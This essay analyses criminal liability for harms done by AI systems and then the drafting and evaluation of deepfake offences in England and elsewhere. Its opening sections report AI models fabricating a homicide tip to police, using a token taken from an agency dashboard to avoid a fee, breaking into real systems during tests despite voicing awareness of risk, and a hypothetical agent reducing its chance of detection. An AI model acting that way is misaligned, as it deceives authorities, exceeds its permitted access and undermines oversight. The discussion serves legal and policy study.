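On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned it to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of those pages had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and mentioned a sighting of "someone matching the description" near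 a street named on the page. The page contained no description. Claude submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Suppose a prosecutor wanted to bring a charge. Section 4906 of Pennsylvania's Crimes Code makes it an offence, with a maximum of one year in prison, to pretend to give the police information about a crime when one knows that one has none. The prosecutor would have to prove that:

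1. someone pretended to give the police information about a crime;
2. a person is legally responsible for that pretence; and
3. that person knew there was no information to give.

The pretence is easy to establish. The offence concerns the pretence, not whether a detective believed it, so it would not help a defence lawyer much to argue that the message went to a spam folder and never reached the police. The lawyer would do better to argue that the conduct was too trivial to punish, since Pennsylvania has a version of the Model Penal Code's rule on dismissing harmless cases.

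It is harder to show that a person is responsible, since Claude is not a legal person. The candidates are normally the user who set the task, the operator who ran the system and the developer who built the model. In Philadelphia, Anthropic filled all three roles through its staff, so there were no separate companies to blame each other. Pennsylvania law can make people responsible for what they cause an "innocent or irresponsible person" to do. A court might apply the same idea to a program, or treat the program as an instrument, like a letter. Either way, the human behind it must have the fault that the offence requires, which in this case is knowledge.

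The employee who set the task is in the same position as the user. The employee presumably knew that Claude would visit random pages, but had no reason to know that one would be about a murder. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but did not rule out submitting forms. That omission may have been careless, but it would not satisfy a requirement of knowledge.

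The staff who ran and monitored the test are in the operator's position. They learned of the tip about ten weeks after Claude sent it, and a person cannot commit this offence by finding out later.

The developers who trained the model surely knew that language models sometimes make things up. Sachoulidou cites the German legal scholar Susanne Beck, who doubts that an abstract awareness of possible damage is enough for intent. Such awareness is different from knowing that a particular message about a particular murder is false.

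The prosecutor could try charging the company itself. But for most offences in the Crimes Code, Pennsylvania convicts a company only if its board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence, and nothing made public so far suggests that any of them did.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the model. Anthropic thinks Claude was "only" producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. The police stress that the system presented a fabrication as coming from someone who knew about a homicide. Both descriptions could be accurate. Even if a court accepted that a model can know things, the prosecutor would struggle to prove what this one knew.

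### Would a lower standard of fault help?

The charge fails because the offence requires knowledge. A legislature could create a separate offence of negligently letting an automated system send false reports to the police, but it is less clear whether a charge under that offence would succeed.

Suppose the test covered 100,000 pages, one page in 5,000 had a form as sensitive as the police one, and Claude submitted one such form in ten. (These numbers are invented.) Anthropic should then have expected two bad submissions:

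100,000 × 1/5,000 × 1/10 = 2

The chance of at least one false submission would be about 86%. Anyone who did this calculation in advance would have thought one likely, but could not have predicted when it would happen or who would receive it. The prosecutor could add that it would have been easy to forbid all form submissions or to run the test on copies of the pages. The defence could answer that most web forms are harmless and that banning logins, purchases and destructive submissions is a reasonable effort, and a jury could accept either side's argument.

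Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024) describe a "negligence dilemma" in *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, written for the Council of Europe's committee on crime problems. People who deploy an AI system can foresee that it may cause harm but cannot predict how. If this unpredictability excuses them, they are never liable for what the system does, but if they ought to have foreseen every possible harm, they are always liable, which amounts to strict liability.

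Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez argue that deployers cannot excuse harm by saying that AI is uncontrollable. They compare the deployer to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out. The manager cannot plead that tigers are uncontrollable, because that is why they are kept in cages. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez also reject strict criminal liability, because AI has large benefits. They suggest that states might punish people only if they fell short of the state of the art or failed to take reasonable measures against the risk.

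The tiger example shows that unpredictability can create a duty of care, but it makes most deployers look more culpable than they are, because nobody benefits from a loose tiger. A closer comparison is a delivery firm with 10,000 vans on the road. Its director can be nearly certain that one of them will injure somebody this year, but is not a criminal if the firm maintains its vans and trains its drivers. Lawyers call the risk that remains after proper precautions "permissible" or "socially acceptable".

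It is hard to say how much risk that should be with AI. The discussion paper's example is a useful chatbot that gives false and possibly defamatory information once in 10,000 uses. Even at that rate, a chatbot used ten million times a day would do so 1,000 times a day. Sachoulidou adds that lawmakers have to set the limit before anyone has much experience of the technology, and that victims may have to put up with some harms without redress. But Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez propose an exemption from criminal liability only, so a legislature could decide that a risk is too ordinary to punish and still make the company compensate victims for the damage.

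A new offence based on negligence would also have to exclude ordinary witnesses. If every careless false report were a crime, a passer-by who misremembered the colour of a car could be prosecuted, and fewer people would call the police.

People can also become at fault later, once they know about a risk. If Anthropic had restarted the same test on 29 September with the same instructions, its staff would have knowingly taken a risk. Instead, the company had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations by the time it published its report on 9 October.

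### When many people each did a part

In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote about "the problem of many hands" among public officials. Sachoulidou and Panattoni both apply it to AI. Different people design, train, test, sell and monitor an AI system, so a court may struggle to identify which mistake caused the harm. Large companies have always raised this problem, but AI adds to it because the system may behave in ways that none of these people could predict.

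Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports a likely example of harm that cannot be traced to one responsible person. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Who misunderstood what is not public, so this example is invented. Oscar works at an AI company and writes a hacking exercise, believing that the company's partner has cut off network access. Priya, who works at the partner, leaves the connection on because she believes the company has told its model to attack only dummy targets. Quentin reviews the logs, but his manager has asked him to look only for cheating. The model breaks into a real clinic's server and deletes a week of appointments.

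The right legal response depends on facts that the phrase "many hands" leaves out. If Priya knew that the model could reach the clinic and lied about it, she is the wrongdoer, and the involvement of other people only makes her harder to identify.

The case is harder if all three were slightly careless, because their small faults do not combine to make any one of them seriously at fault. A prosecutor could single out Priya because her mistake came last or is easiest to prove, but she would then bear the blame for the whole disaster. This differs from harm that builds up from thousands of similar acts, like Lena's clip, because here a single event did all the damage and each person's part may have been essential to it.

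Alternatively, all three may have behaved sensibly, given what they had been told. In that case, the failure lies in how the two organisations worked together, since nobody had the job of checking that Oscar and Priya believed the same thing.

Most of these failures are omissions, and criminal law generally punishes an omission only if the person had a duty to act. Panattoni found no such duty for providers of generative AI in EU or US law. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report incidents, but Panattoni does not think this amounts to a duty to prevent each harm.

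A legislature could create a duty for a named person. Abbott and Sarch discuss such a scheme, in which each AI system would have a designated "responsible person". This would give prosecutors somebody to charge, but it would be fair only if that person had the authority to stop the system and enough time to notice the danger. Otherwise, the company would have appointed someone in advance to take the blame for harm they could not prevent. Sachoulidou raises the same concern about human supervisors, who may react too late because long periods of passive monitoring dull their attention.

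### Five proposed answers

The table compares the main proposals for dealing with missing fault and applies each one to the Philadelphia tip.

| Proposal | Who answers | What has to be shown about them | The Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent agency or complicity | The human behind the system | The fault that the ordinary crime requires | No liability |
| Negligent use or reckless release | Whoever used or released the system | They should have seen the risk, or saw it and carried on | Arguable for negligence, doubtful for recklessness |
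| Corporate failure to prevent harm | The company | It lacked reasonable precautions | Depends on how good its testing rules were |
| Strict regulatory liability with insurance | The company or its insurer | Its system caused the damage | The company pays any cost to the police |
| Punishing the AI system | The system | Something that stands in for a guilty mind | A penalty for the model, such as deletion |

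### Innocent agents and recruited humans

Someone who sends a child to steal a wallet is the thief, because the child is only an "innocent agent". Courts can treat AI similarly, which covers the fraudster who tells an AI agent to cheat people on a list. The main advantage of this approach is that it keeps the requirement of wrongdoing intact.

Holding a person guilty of a crime committed through an innocent agent works less well if the agent chooses the crime. Bot Mutiny describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was helping with a researcher's statistics project. A state agency charged a fee for querying its database, and the model avoided paying by using a token that it had taken from the agency's public dashboard. If the researcher did not know how the model was getting the data, the model was not acting as the agent of a guilty person.

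The problem is more complicated when an AI agent can hire people. Suppose Rosa asks an agent to find out what a rival business charges. Without telling her, it hires a courier to take a confidential price list from the rival's reception desk. If it tells him that the rival has agreed to this, he, like Rosa, is innocent, and nobody has committed theft. If he realises that he is stealing, he is guilty, but the recruiter, who would normally be the more serious offender, cannot be prosecuted because it is an AI. Charging the courier with conspiracy would probably fail, because conspiracy generally requires an agreement with another person.

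If a legislature filled the gap by extending complicity to Rosa or the company that supplied her agent, it could convict them of a crime that misdescribes what they did. Panattoni notes that even recklessness is a controversial basis for convicting someone of helping with another person's crime, and would rule out negligence. An accomplice to theft is convicted of theft, so if negligence were enough, a careless software company would be labelled a thief. If Rosa was reckless in giving the agent a budget and no limits, an offence that describes her recklessness would be fairer.

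### Reckless release

Sachoulidou discusses an offence that would punish people for releasing a system with unlimited possibilities for learning and without sufficient safeguards. The crime would be complete on release, so prosecutors would not have to trace a particular harm back through the system. The offence would still require wrongdoing if they had to prove that the developer knew the safeguards were inadequate, but that requirement would be much weaker if an honest misjudgement were enough to convict.

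This offence might well not cover the cases that lead people to call for it. The danger in Philadelphia came from a model with live internet access and incomplete instructions, not from unlimited learning. The phrase "sufficient safeguards" is also vague. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez remind states that under the European Convention on Human Rights nobody may be convicted of something that was not a crime when they did it, and courts take this to mean that offences must be defined reasonably clearly.

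Technical standards could make the offence clearer, but Sachoulidou points out that industry helps to write them and may aim to keep its own costs down. A developer who had met a weak standard would have a good defence. Sachoulidou also worries about over-criminalisation and stalled innovation, and notes that most EU countries do not produce AI systems, so their legislatures may lack the knowledge to write such an offence. She still favours legislation, because inaction leaves victims without a criminal remedy.

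Many countries already punish people who cause death by gross negligence, whatever equipment they used, so the gap in the law is smaller than it looks for the gravest harms. A reckless-release offence would add most where the harm was less serious or had not happened yet, which is where punishment is hardest to justify.

### Companies that fail to prevent harm

Panattoni thinks it makes more sense to hold the company liable than to look for one guilty employee when the failure was shared. Under this proposal, a company would be criminally liable if its intentional or reckless failure to meet the required standard of care resulted in serious harm. This fits the case of Oscar, Priya and Quentin. Their employers could have appointed someone to check the network. If senior managers knew that such misunderstandings were common and did nothing, the companies did wrong, even though no single employee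 did much wrong.

Under a British law in force since September 2025, a large organisation commits a crime if an employee or other "associated person" commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent this. A prosecutor must show that the associated person committed fraud. An AI agent is not a person and cannot be dishonest in the legal sense, so the offence does not cover fraud carried out by an AI agent alone, even though it seems most needed there.

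Parliament could extend the offence of failing to prevent fraud to conduct that *would* be fraud if a person had done it knowing the facts. The company would then be guilty of failing to prevent something that was not itself a crime. That is defensible if the offence punishes the company for its bad procedures. But under the present offence, the company has to prove that its procedures were reasonable. If it cannot do so because its records are poor, the court convicts it even though no one has shown that it did wrong.

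A corporate conviction also has to achieve more than a regulator's fine. Panattoni argues that criminal courts can reward a company for improving its compliance, whereas civil courts cannot order it to take such steps to reduce its punishment. But regulators can often make companies change, and the EU's AI Office can now hold them to binding promises. A conviction mainly adds censure, which is worth having if managers knew about a danger and ignored it. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez say that the usual arguments about corporate criminal liability also apply to AI. These arguments include the complaint that fines fall on shareholders and staff who had no say.

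### Paying without blame

Under strict regulatory liability, the company that provides an AI system pays for damage the system causes, even if the company was not at fault, and the law can require it to carry insurance. The EU has partly adopted this approach. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for certain damage from defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. A claimant must still show that the product was defective. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not wasted police time.

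Suppose a company's agents carry out ten million tasks a year, and one task in a million causes £20,000 of damage. Ten people a year suffer a loss, and the total cost is £200,000, or 2p per task. An extra check would cost £50,000 a year and prevent half the accidents. If the company must compensate the victims without anyone having to prove it was careless, the check would save it £100,000 a year in compensation, so it has a reason to pay for the check.

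This rule drops the requirement of wrongdoing, which is acceptable because paying compensation does not condemn anyone. The Philadelphia police could bill Anthropic for any time the tip wasted without claiming that anyone at Anthropic had lied to them. The same rule would be much harsher in criminal law, since people could go to prison for harm they had done everything reasonable to avoid.

Money is a poor remedy for some harms. No payment really compensates the family of a murder victim for false hope about the case, and no insurer could cover a large enough catastrophe. Panattoni also points out that lawsuits depend on private citizens, and some harms to the public interest have no individual victim who could sue. A regulator can respond to those harms by imposing charges or safety orders itself.

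### Punishing the system

The remaining proposal is to punish the AI itself. Abbott and Sarch reject it because it would require radical changes to the law, and they think modest changes to the offences that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would work better. They don't consider the proposal absurd, since courts already punish companies, which have no minds of their own, and some crimes require no guilty mind. Punishing a system might also express public condemnation and deter those who build such systems.

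Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez object that a chatbot cannot see itself as morally responsible or understand retribution, and cannot go to prison. Sachoulidou agrees, but relies partly on the claim that AI systems can do only one or a few specific tasks. This is outdated, because a model can now invent and perform tasks on random webpages. The argument about moral understanding does not depend on that claim and still stands.

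Recent tests make it harder to say that models have nothing resembling awareness of risk. While assessing its earlier security incidents, Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model produced text acknowledging a greater possibility of real-world harm and still took offensive actions. A jury might call that recklessness in a human defendant. Anthropic also reports that in some of the incidents its models tried to stop the task. But producing a statement about risk, and even acting on it, does not show that a system can understand why others condemn it, and without that understanding a criminal sentence loses much of its purpose.

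Nerantzi and Sartor try to avoid this problem by moving from blame to deterrence. They describe a *machina economica*, a machine that behaves like the calculating individual of economic theory. Such a machine may not deserve blame, but a penalty can still change what it does if it counts the penalty as a loss. Their proposed system of penalties is separate from criminal law, and it neither requires wrongdoing nor treats the machine as guilty.

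A trading agent might expect a profit of 100 from manipulating a market, before any penalty, and 80 from trading honestly. If the chance of detection is 10%, any penalty above 200 makes honest trading more profitable, because 100 − (10% × 200) = 80. But the agent could respond by making detection less likely. If it lowers the chance to 5%, a penalty of 300 still leaves an expected profit of 85 from manipulation, more than the 80 from honest trading.

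The approach also assumes that the system weighs gains and recognises the forbidden act. This may be true of a trading agent, but it fits the Philadelphia tip badly, because Claude had nothing obvious to gain by lying to the police. Somebody, most likely the developer through training, also has to make the system weigh the penalty against the gains. The threat then amounts to a safety requirement, which a regulator could impose on the developer directly.

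### Why the minimum-criminalisation principle favours other law here

If no human was at fault, the condemnation in a criminal conviction is false and prison is unjust. Police powers of investigation also matter less than usual, because the company is normally easy to find and holds the records. Ashworth's check on alternatives therefore strongly favours compensation and regulation.

Panattoni believes that a completely non-criminal approach may prove insufficient in the long run. It could leave cases in which "a crime occurs" but the law falls short because nobody can find the guilty mind, and Panattoni suggests looking for a "guilty system" instead. This seems to assume that there was a crime. If there was no guilty mind, the victim has suffered a harm and deserves help, but it does not follow that a crime occurred. Panattoni argues more persuasively that compensation cannot convey that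 someone *should not* have acted as they did. Criminal law still has a role where there is such a person, or a company whose managers ignored a known danger.

Victims and the public also want to know what happened. Air accident investigators tell them by publishing findings without deciding who is to blame, which makes pilots and engineers more willing to talk. Criminal liability for the accident itself could make them less willing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the Philadelphia tip along with other incidents that it said had "minimal real-world impact". If the tip had been a crime regardless of fault, the company would have had a strong reason not to disclose it.

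Voluntary disclosure is not enough either, because a company chooses what to disclose and how to describe it. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed Anthropic's openness but said it underlined the need for independent verification. A regulator could require companies to keep logs of what their agents do on live websites, check them at set intervals, and report any false statement to a public authority within, say, three days of finding it. Anthropic took nine or ten days to tell the police about the tip after discovering it.

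Such duties also answer the most serious objection to a fault requirement, that it rewards companies for knowing as little as possible. A manager who switches off the logs so that nobody will find out what the agents are doing has made a deliberate choice, and a prosecutor can prove that choice without attributing knowledge to any model.

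## Writing a narrow offence and finding out whether it works

If a legislature has worked through the earlier questions and still concludes that it needs a new offence, the wording determines whom the police can arrest. Suppose it wants to criminalise making or sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. For each of the main drafting choices, the table shows the most relevant principle and invented examples of a broad and a narrow wording.

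| Choice | Principle | Broad wording | Narrow wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or result | Harm principle | "makes a sexual image of another person" | "... and so causes that person serious distress" |
| Fault | Harm principle | "without that person's consent" | "... intending to cause distress" |
| Link to the harm | Harm principle | "does anything that could help someone make one" | "helps someone, intending them to make one" |
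| Consent and reporting | Both | "shares such an image for any reason" | "shares it without consent, except to report it" |
| Safety testing | Minimum criminalisation | No exception | "unless authorised to test the system" |
| Penalty | Minimum criminalisation | "up to seven years" | "up to six months, or two years if the offender meant to humiliate" |
| Children who offend | Minimum criminalisation | "any person aged 10 or over" | "a person under 18 only if a warning would not be enough" |
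| Review | Minimum criminalisation | No end date | "expires after five years unless Parliament renews it" |

Narrow wording is not always better. If the offence required serious distress, the victim would have to give evidence about her mental health, and the maker of the image would go free if she coped well. The Harmful Conduct Principle does not require proof of distress, because it covers conduct that wrongfully risks harm. An offence can omit the harmful result if the conduct is nearly always risky, though people disagree about whether that is true of making an image that nobody else will see. The case for requiring a harmful result is stronger where the conduct is usually harmless, as with posting an unlabelled AI clip.

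### Fault and the link to the harm

In England and Wales, the 2015 offence of disclosing private sexual photographs had a narrow fault element, an intention to cause distress, so it did not cover people who shared pictures to amuse their friends. Since 31 January 2024, the basic offence has required only that the defendant intentionally shared the image without consent and without reasonably believing there was consent.

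The Law Society of Scotland sees a similar gap in Scots law, according to Scottish Legal News' *Law Society backs ‘future-proofed’ law against deepfake pornography*. The Society told members of the Scottish Parliament that the existing offence does not cover disclosing images for gratification, or making or commissioning them. It also urged them to consider "technology-neutral" wording, so that new software does not make the law out of date again.

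The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains a compromise on fault for real intimate photographs, which was not yet in force in July 2026. Taking such a photograph without consent will carry up to six months in prison, unless the defendant proves a reasonable excuse. If the photographer meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification, the maximum rises to two years and that defence is not available. A jury unsure of the motive can still convict of the lesser offence.

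Parliament did not grade the offence of creating a deepfake in this way. A man who makes one to humiliate a colleague but has not yet shared it faces at most six months in prison.

The Act is also inconsistent about people who make someone else's offence possible. Someone who installs a hidden camera will be guilty only if they intend to enable an offence, and faces at most two years, but someone who supplies an intimate image generator can get three years without proof of intention. A legislature that wants a narrower offence for suppliers could borrow the wording on cameras.

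### Defences and safety testing

Lack of consent should be part of the definition of the offence, because a person who agreed to an image has not been wronged by it. The prosecution then has to prove it. Exceptions for reporting have more to do with limiting the law's side-effects. A friend may need to forward an image to the police, and a journalist may need a copy to investigate a website. A statute can contain both a general defence of "reasonable excuse" and a list of specific exceptions. The general defence can cover people whom nobody thought of, but they can't be sure before a trial that it applies to them. The list gives more certainty but will always leave somebody out.

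Developers need to know whether their models will produce illegal images, and the obvious test is to prompt the models for them. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the law prevented companies from running this test, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did, for child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Companies therefore could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked.

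The government's answer was a power to create a defence for authorised testers, which is now in the Act. As the memorandum describes it:

1. Ministers make regulations, which Parliament must approve.
2. Ministers authorise particular people or organisations to test, and can attach conditions.
3. They can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and charge fees to cover their costs.
4. The regulations can make it an offence, punishable only by a fine, to break the conditions.

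Parliament does not vote on each authorisation. The UK government says that the list of testers may need to change quickly.

An open exception for "research" would be simpler than authorisation, but collectors of abuse images would claim to be researchers. But under authorisation, an independent critic needs the government's permission to test a product the government may itself be using.

Sexual deepfakes of adults may not need such tight control. A developer can test a model on photographs of adult volunteers, and their consent means that the developer commits no creation offence. Nobody can give that consent for images of children, so the defence is essential in those cases.

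### Penalties in three countries

According to Jareborg, an offence's range of penalties is meant to indicate how blameworthy that type of conduct is. Countries disagree widely about sexual deepfakes. The table's maximum sentences for South Korea and Australia come from Bailie's August 2026 briefing.

| Place | Conduct | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Making | 7 years |
| | Possessing, buying, saving or watching | 3 years |
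| Australia (federal) | Transmitting | 6 years, or 7 if the sender also made or altered the material |
| Victoria | Making, distributing or threatening to distribute | 3 years |
| New South Wales | Making, or threatening to make | 3 years |
| South Australia | Making or distributing | 2 years |
| | Threatening to distribute | 1 year |
| England and Wales | Making or requesting | 6 months |
| | Sharing | 6 months, or 2 years with intent to distress or for sexual gratification |
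| | Threatening to share | 2 years |

Australian federal law treats transmitting a deepfake as the main wrong and making it only as an aggravating factor, so someone who makes one and never sends it could be prosecuted only under state law. England punishes making a deepfake as a wrong in itself, but lightly. South Korea punishes nearly everyone who handles one, and its maximum sentence for watching a deepfake is six times the English maximum for making one.

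The harm principle gives only weak support for punishing viewers. Their demand may encourage people to make more images, but that harm depends on someone else's choice. A three-year maximum also relies heavily on prosecutors to distinguish a paying customer from a teenager who looked at a friend's phone.

### Children who offend

A 14-year-old boy who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate may do her as much harm as an adult would, but he is usually less to blame. English law can still treat him more severely than an adult who makes a fake of another adult. The offence of creating a deepfake covers only images of adults, so a fake of a 14-year-old falls under the older law on indecent images of children, which carries a sentence of up to ten years. A court is unlikely to give him anything near that, but a criminal record and the label of sex offender could stay with him into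 adulthood.

Under the minimum-criminalisation principle, a legislature should consider whether a police warning, deletion of the images and action by the school would work. These measures have to protect the victim, who may otherwise sit in the same classroom as the boy the next morning.

The 2026 Act takes some account of the offender's age in the photograph offence for sexual gratification. An adult offender will go on the sex offenders' register after any prison sentence, after a community sentence of at least 12 months, or if the victim was under 18. An offender under 18 will go on it only after a sentence of at least 12 months in custody. The same threshold would suit under-18s who commit deepfake offences.

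### Treating the law as a prediction

A minister who says that a new offence will protect women from deepfakes is making a prediction. To make that prediction testable, the minister should say before the law starts what will change, by how much and by when. For example, the minister might predict that the share of women under 30 who have discovered a sexual deepfake of themselves in the past year will fall by a quarter within three years. The government would need to survey women before the offence begins, because it cannot collect a baseline afterwards. Jareborg warns that it can take a long time to learn whether an offence is needed, so a review after two years may have to rely on early signs.

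Police figures are a poor substitute for such a survey because they combine several things:

Recorded offences = offences committed × share that victims report × share of reports that police record

Suppose a law cuts the number of deepfakes from 10,000 to 8,000 a year and gives victims more confidence to report them, so that the share reported rises from 10% to 15%. If the police record every report, recorded offences will rise from 1,000 to 1,200, and the law will look like a failure even though it has reduced the number of deepfakes.

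### What the English figures show

The best recent figures cover the sharing of intimate images of all kinds, and threats to share them. In *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, Jones analysed data that the domestic abuse charity Refuge obtained from 25 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales, not including London's Metropolitan Police. Between July 2021 and February 2026 these forces recorded 21,905 offences, and 1,047 of them (4.8%) led to a charge or summons.

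Recorded offences rose from 4,058 in the year to June 2022 to 5,151 in the year to June 2025, while charges fell from 236 to 233, possibly because police and prosecutors can handle only so many cases, regardless of the law.

In 56% of all recorded cases, the police had identified a suspect but charged nobody. In just over half of these, the victim did not support further action. In the rest, the victim did, but there were problems with the evidence. Jones attributes much of this to the police, who sometimes blamed victims or were slow to seize suspects' devices. The figures don't show why victims withdrew, and some may only have wanted the image taken down.

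Differences between forces suggest that police practice affects how often cases lead to a charge. Cheshire charged someone in 10.4% of cases, compared with 3.0% in Devon and Cornwall. If all 25 forces had matched Cheshire's rate, there would have been about 2,270 charges instead of 1,047. That estimate may be too high, because forces may record different kinds of case.

Figures from West Midlands Police, which Jones's totals leave out, can be used to compare the periods before and after the law changed in January 2024. The "no suspect" row combines two of the force's outcome categories.

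| | Year to June 2023 | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 | July 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 823 | 648 | 904 | 709 |
| Charged | 20 | 16 | 20 | 10 |
| No suspect identified | 164 (20%) | 161 (25%) | 233 (26%) | 227 (32%) |

Removing the need to prove an intention to cause distress did not lead to more charges. The force recorded only 87 cases under the basic consent offence in its first full year, and two led to charges. The share of cases with no suspect rose by more than half, a problem that changing the fault element could not fix. In the final period, 105 cases were still open, so the number of charges may rise.

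None of this data shows deepfakes separately. A Home Office minister said in January 2026 that the government holds no central count of offences involving them (Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026)). When someone asked Greater Manchester Police (2026) about investigations into Grok images, the force searched its sexual offence records for the keyword "AI" and found no cases involving Grok or X between 1 December 2025 and 13 January 2026. The search could have missed a record that said "fake nude" instead of "AI".

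Counts of arrests and convictions can also mislead. West Midlands Police points out that officers may invite a suspect to a voluntary interview instead of making an arrest. The Crown Prosecution Service does not centrally collate figures on how many defendants are convicted and sent to prison. Convictions under a new offence start from zero, so they can only rise at first. Kingsley Napley's *New guidance to prosecutors on revenge porn* reports that courts convicted 11 people in the first few months of the 2015 offence. Of the five people in the latest group who had already been sentenced, one went straight to prison. Judging whether the offence added anything would require knowing how many people courts convicted of harassment or similar crimes for the same conduct before it existed.

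It is too early to judge the creation offence. West Midlands Police had recorded no cases of creating or requesting a deepfake by the end of February 2026, but the offences had existed for only three weeks. Later counts will be hard to interpret too, because a national online reporting service for victims opened on 25 February (NPCC's *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse* (2026)). Reports may go up because of the service, the offence or a real increase in abuse.

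Comparing England with Scotland would be a better test. Scotland had no creation offence when England's began, but people there can use the same apps. Researchers could survey women in both countries each year and see whether the trends diverge. The comparison would be imperfect, since many Scots may think the English law applies to them, but it would reveal more about deterrence than arrest numbers do.

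### Why the Grok investigations stalled

Several British investigations into images made with Grok have failed to identify or prosecute a suspect. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice as X Fails To Hand Over* (2026) describes the same obstacles in the cases of Jess Davies and other women: users were anonymous, victims said X had not answered requests for information, and some suspects were overseas.

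These obstacles reinforce each other. The police may have nothing but a username, and only the platform can connect it to an email address, a payment or the prompts behind an image. Even if the platform hands over this data, it may identify someone British police cannot arrest.

An American case went better for investigators. Court Watch's *FBI got Grok to hand over prompts used to create nonconsensual porn* reports that the FBI obtained a search warrant requiring X to give details of the Grok prompts a man had allegedly used to make more than 200 sexual videos of a woman he knew. The case shows how useful prompts can be as evidence, but because the FBI already had a suspect and was dealing with a company in its own country, it doesn't show how to find an anonymous user abroad.

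A low maximum sentence can make cross-border cases harder. The agreement that lets British authorities demand data directly from American companies covers only offences with a maximum of at least three years. Extradition treaties often require a maximum of at least one year. The creation offence meets neither threshold, so police have to use slower routes or find a more serious offence to investigate. Raising the maximum would help, but it would also expose every offender to a longer sentence to catch a few.

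A legislature could deal with the problem more directly by requiring companies that offer image generators to keep account details and prompts for a fixed period, and to answer a court order within, say, 14 days. Companies would then hold records of many innocent people's private requests, so the period should be short. The requirement would still help victims like Davies more than adding a year to the sentence would, since nobody receives that sentence.

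Acting against the supplier removes the need to find the user. The regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* that the MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into its AI system, Grok.

### Laws passed for their message

Critics may call an offence symbolic if it leads to very few convictions, meaning that the legislature passed it to show disapproval or to look active, and cared less about whether it would work. Jareborg's objection to using punishment to teach the public a lesson applies to such laws.

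The reply is that condemnation matters to victims even if few offenders are convicted. Police Professional's *Closing the intimate image abuse gap* says that police had told survivors for years that nothing could be done, and that after an earlier change in the law these survivors "finally had a legal framework behind them". A woman who knows that what was done to her is a crime may find it easier to complain to an employer or a school, or to stop blaming herself.

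Jareborg could accept part of this, because he does not object to censuring people who deserve it. So the censure argument is strongest when the conduct is a serious wrong and the state makes a real effort to convict those who commit it. If someone threatens to share an image of a woman, which is already a crime, and the police tell her to come back once it has been shared, official censure means little to her. Jones reports that this has happened to some women.

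An offence can also have practical effects without convictions. Sharing intimate images is a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act, so platforms must act proactively against it. A lawmaker who looked only at the 4.8% charge rate would miss any images that platforms blocked because of this duty. But this supports the duty rather than the offence, because Parliament could impose such a duty without making users criminals.

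### When to narrow, replace or repeal an offence

A low charge rate is not by itself a reason to repeal an offence. If one police force's charge rate is three times another's under the same law, the legislature should find out what the force with the higher rate does differently before it considers repeal.

An offence needs narrowing if it mostly catches people the legislature did not have in mind. For a deepfake law, these might be schoolchildren, safety testers, or people who reasonably thought they had consent. It may also need narrowing if companies drop harmless features on legal advice, or if prosecutors use it mainly as an extra charge to bargain with. The remedy should match the problem, for example a higher threshold for children or a clearer exception for testers.

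Regulation should replace an offence if the police can seldom identify users, a few suppliers account for most of the harm, and a regulator can make those suppliers change. All three conditions must hold. If a regulator made the large companies change but abusers moved to software on their own computers, the state would still need the offence to prosecute those abusers.

Repeal makes sense if a fair comparison finds no reduction in harm after several years of serious enforcement, or if another offence already covers the same cases. The decision is harder when the conduct is gravely wrong, because some people will want the state to condemn it whether or not that deters anyone. They should still show that the condemnation is worth the investigations, the criminal records and the mistakes. If platforms' duties depend on the offence, the legislature has to write those duties into regulatory law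 before it repeals the crime, or repeal will end them too.
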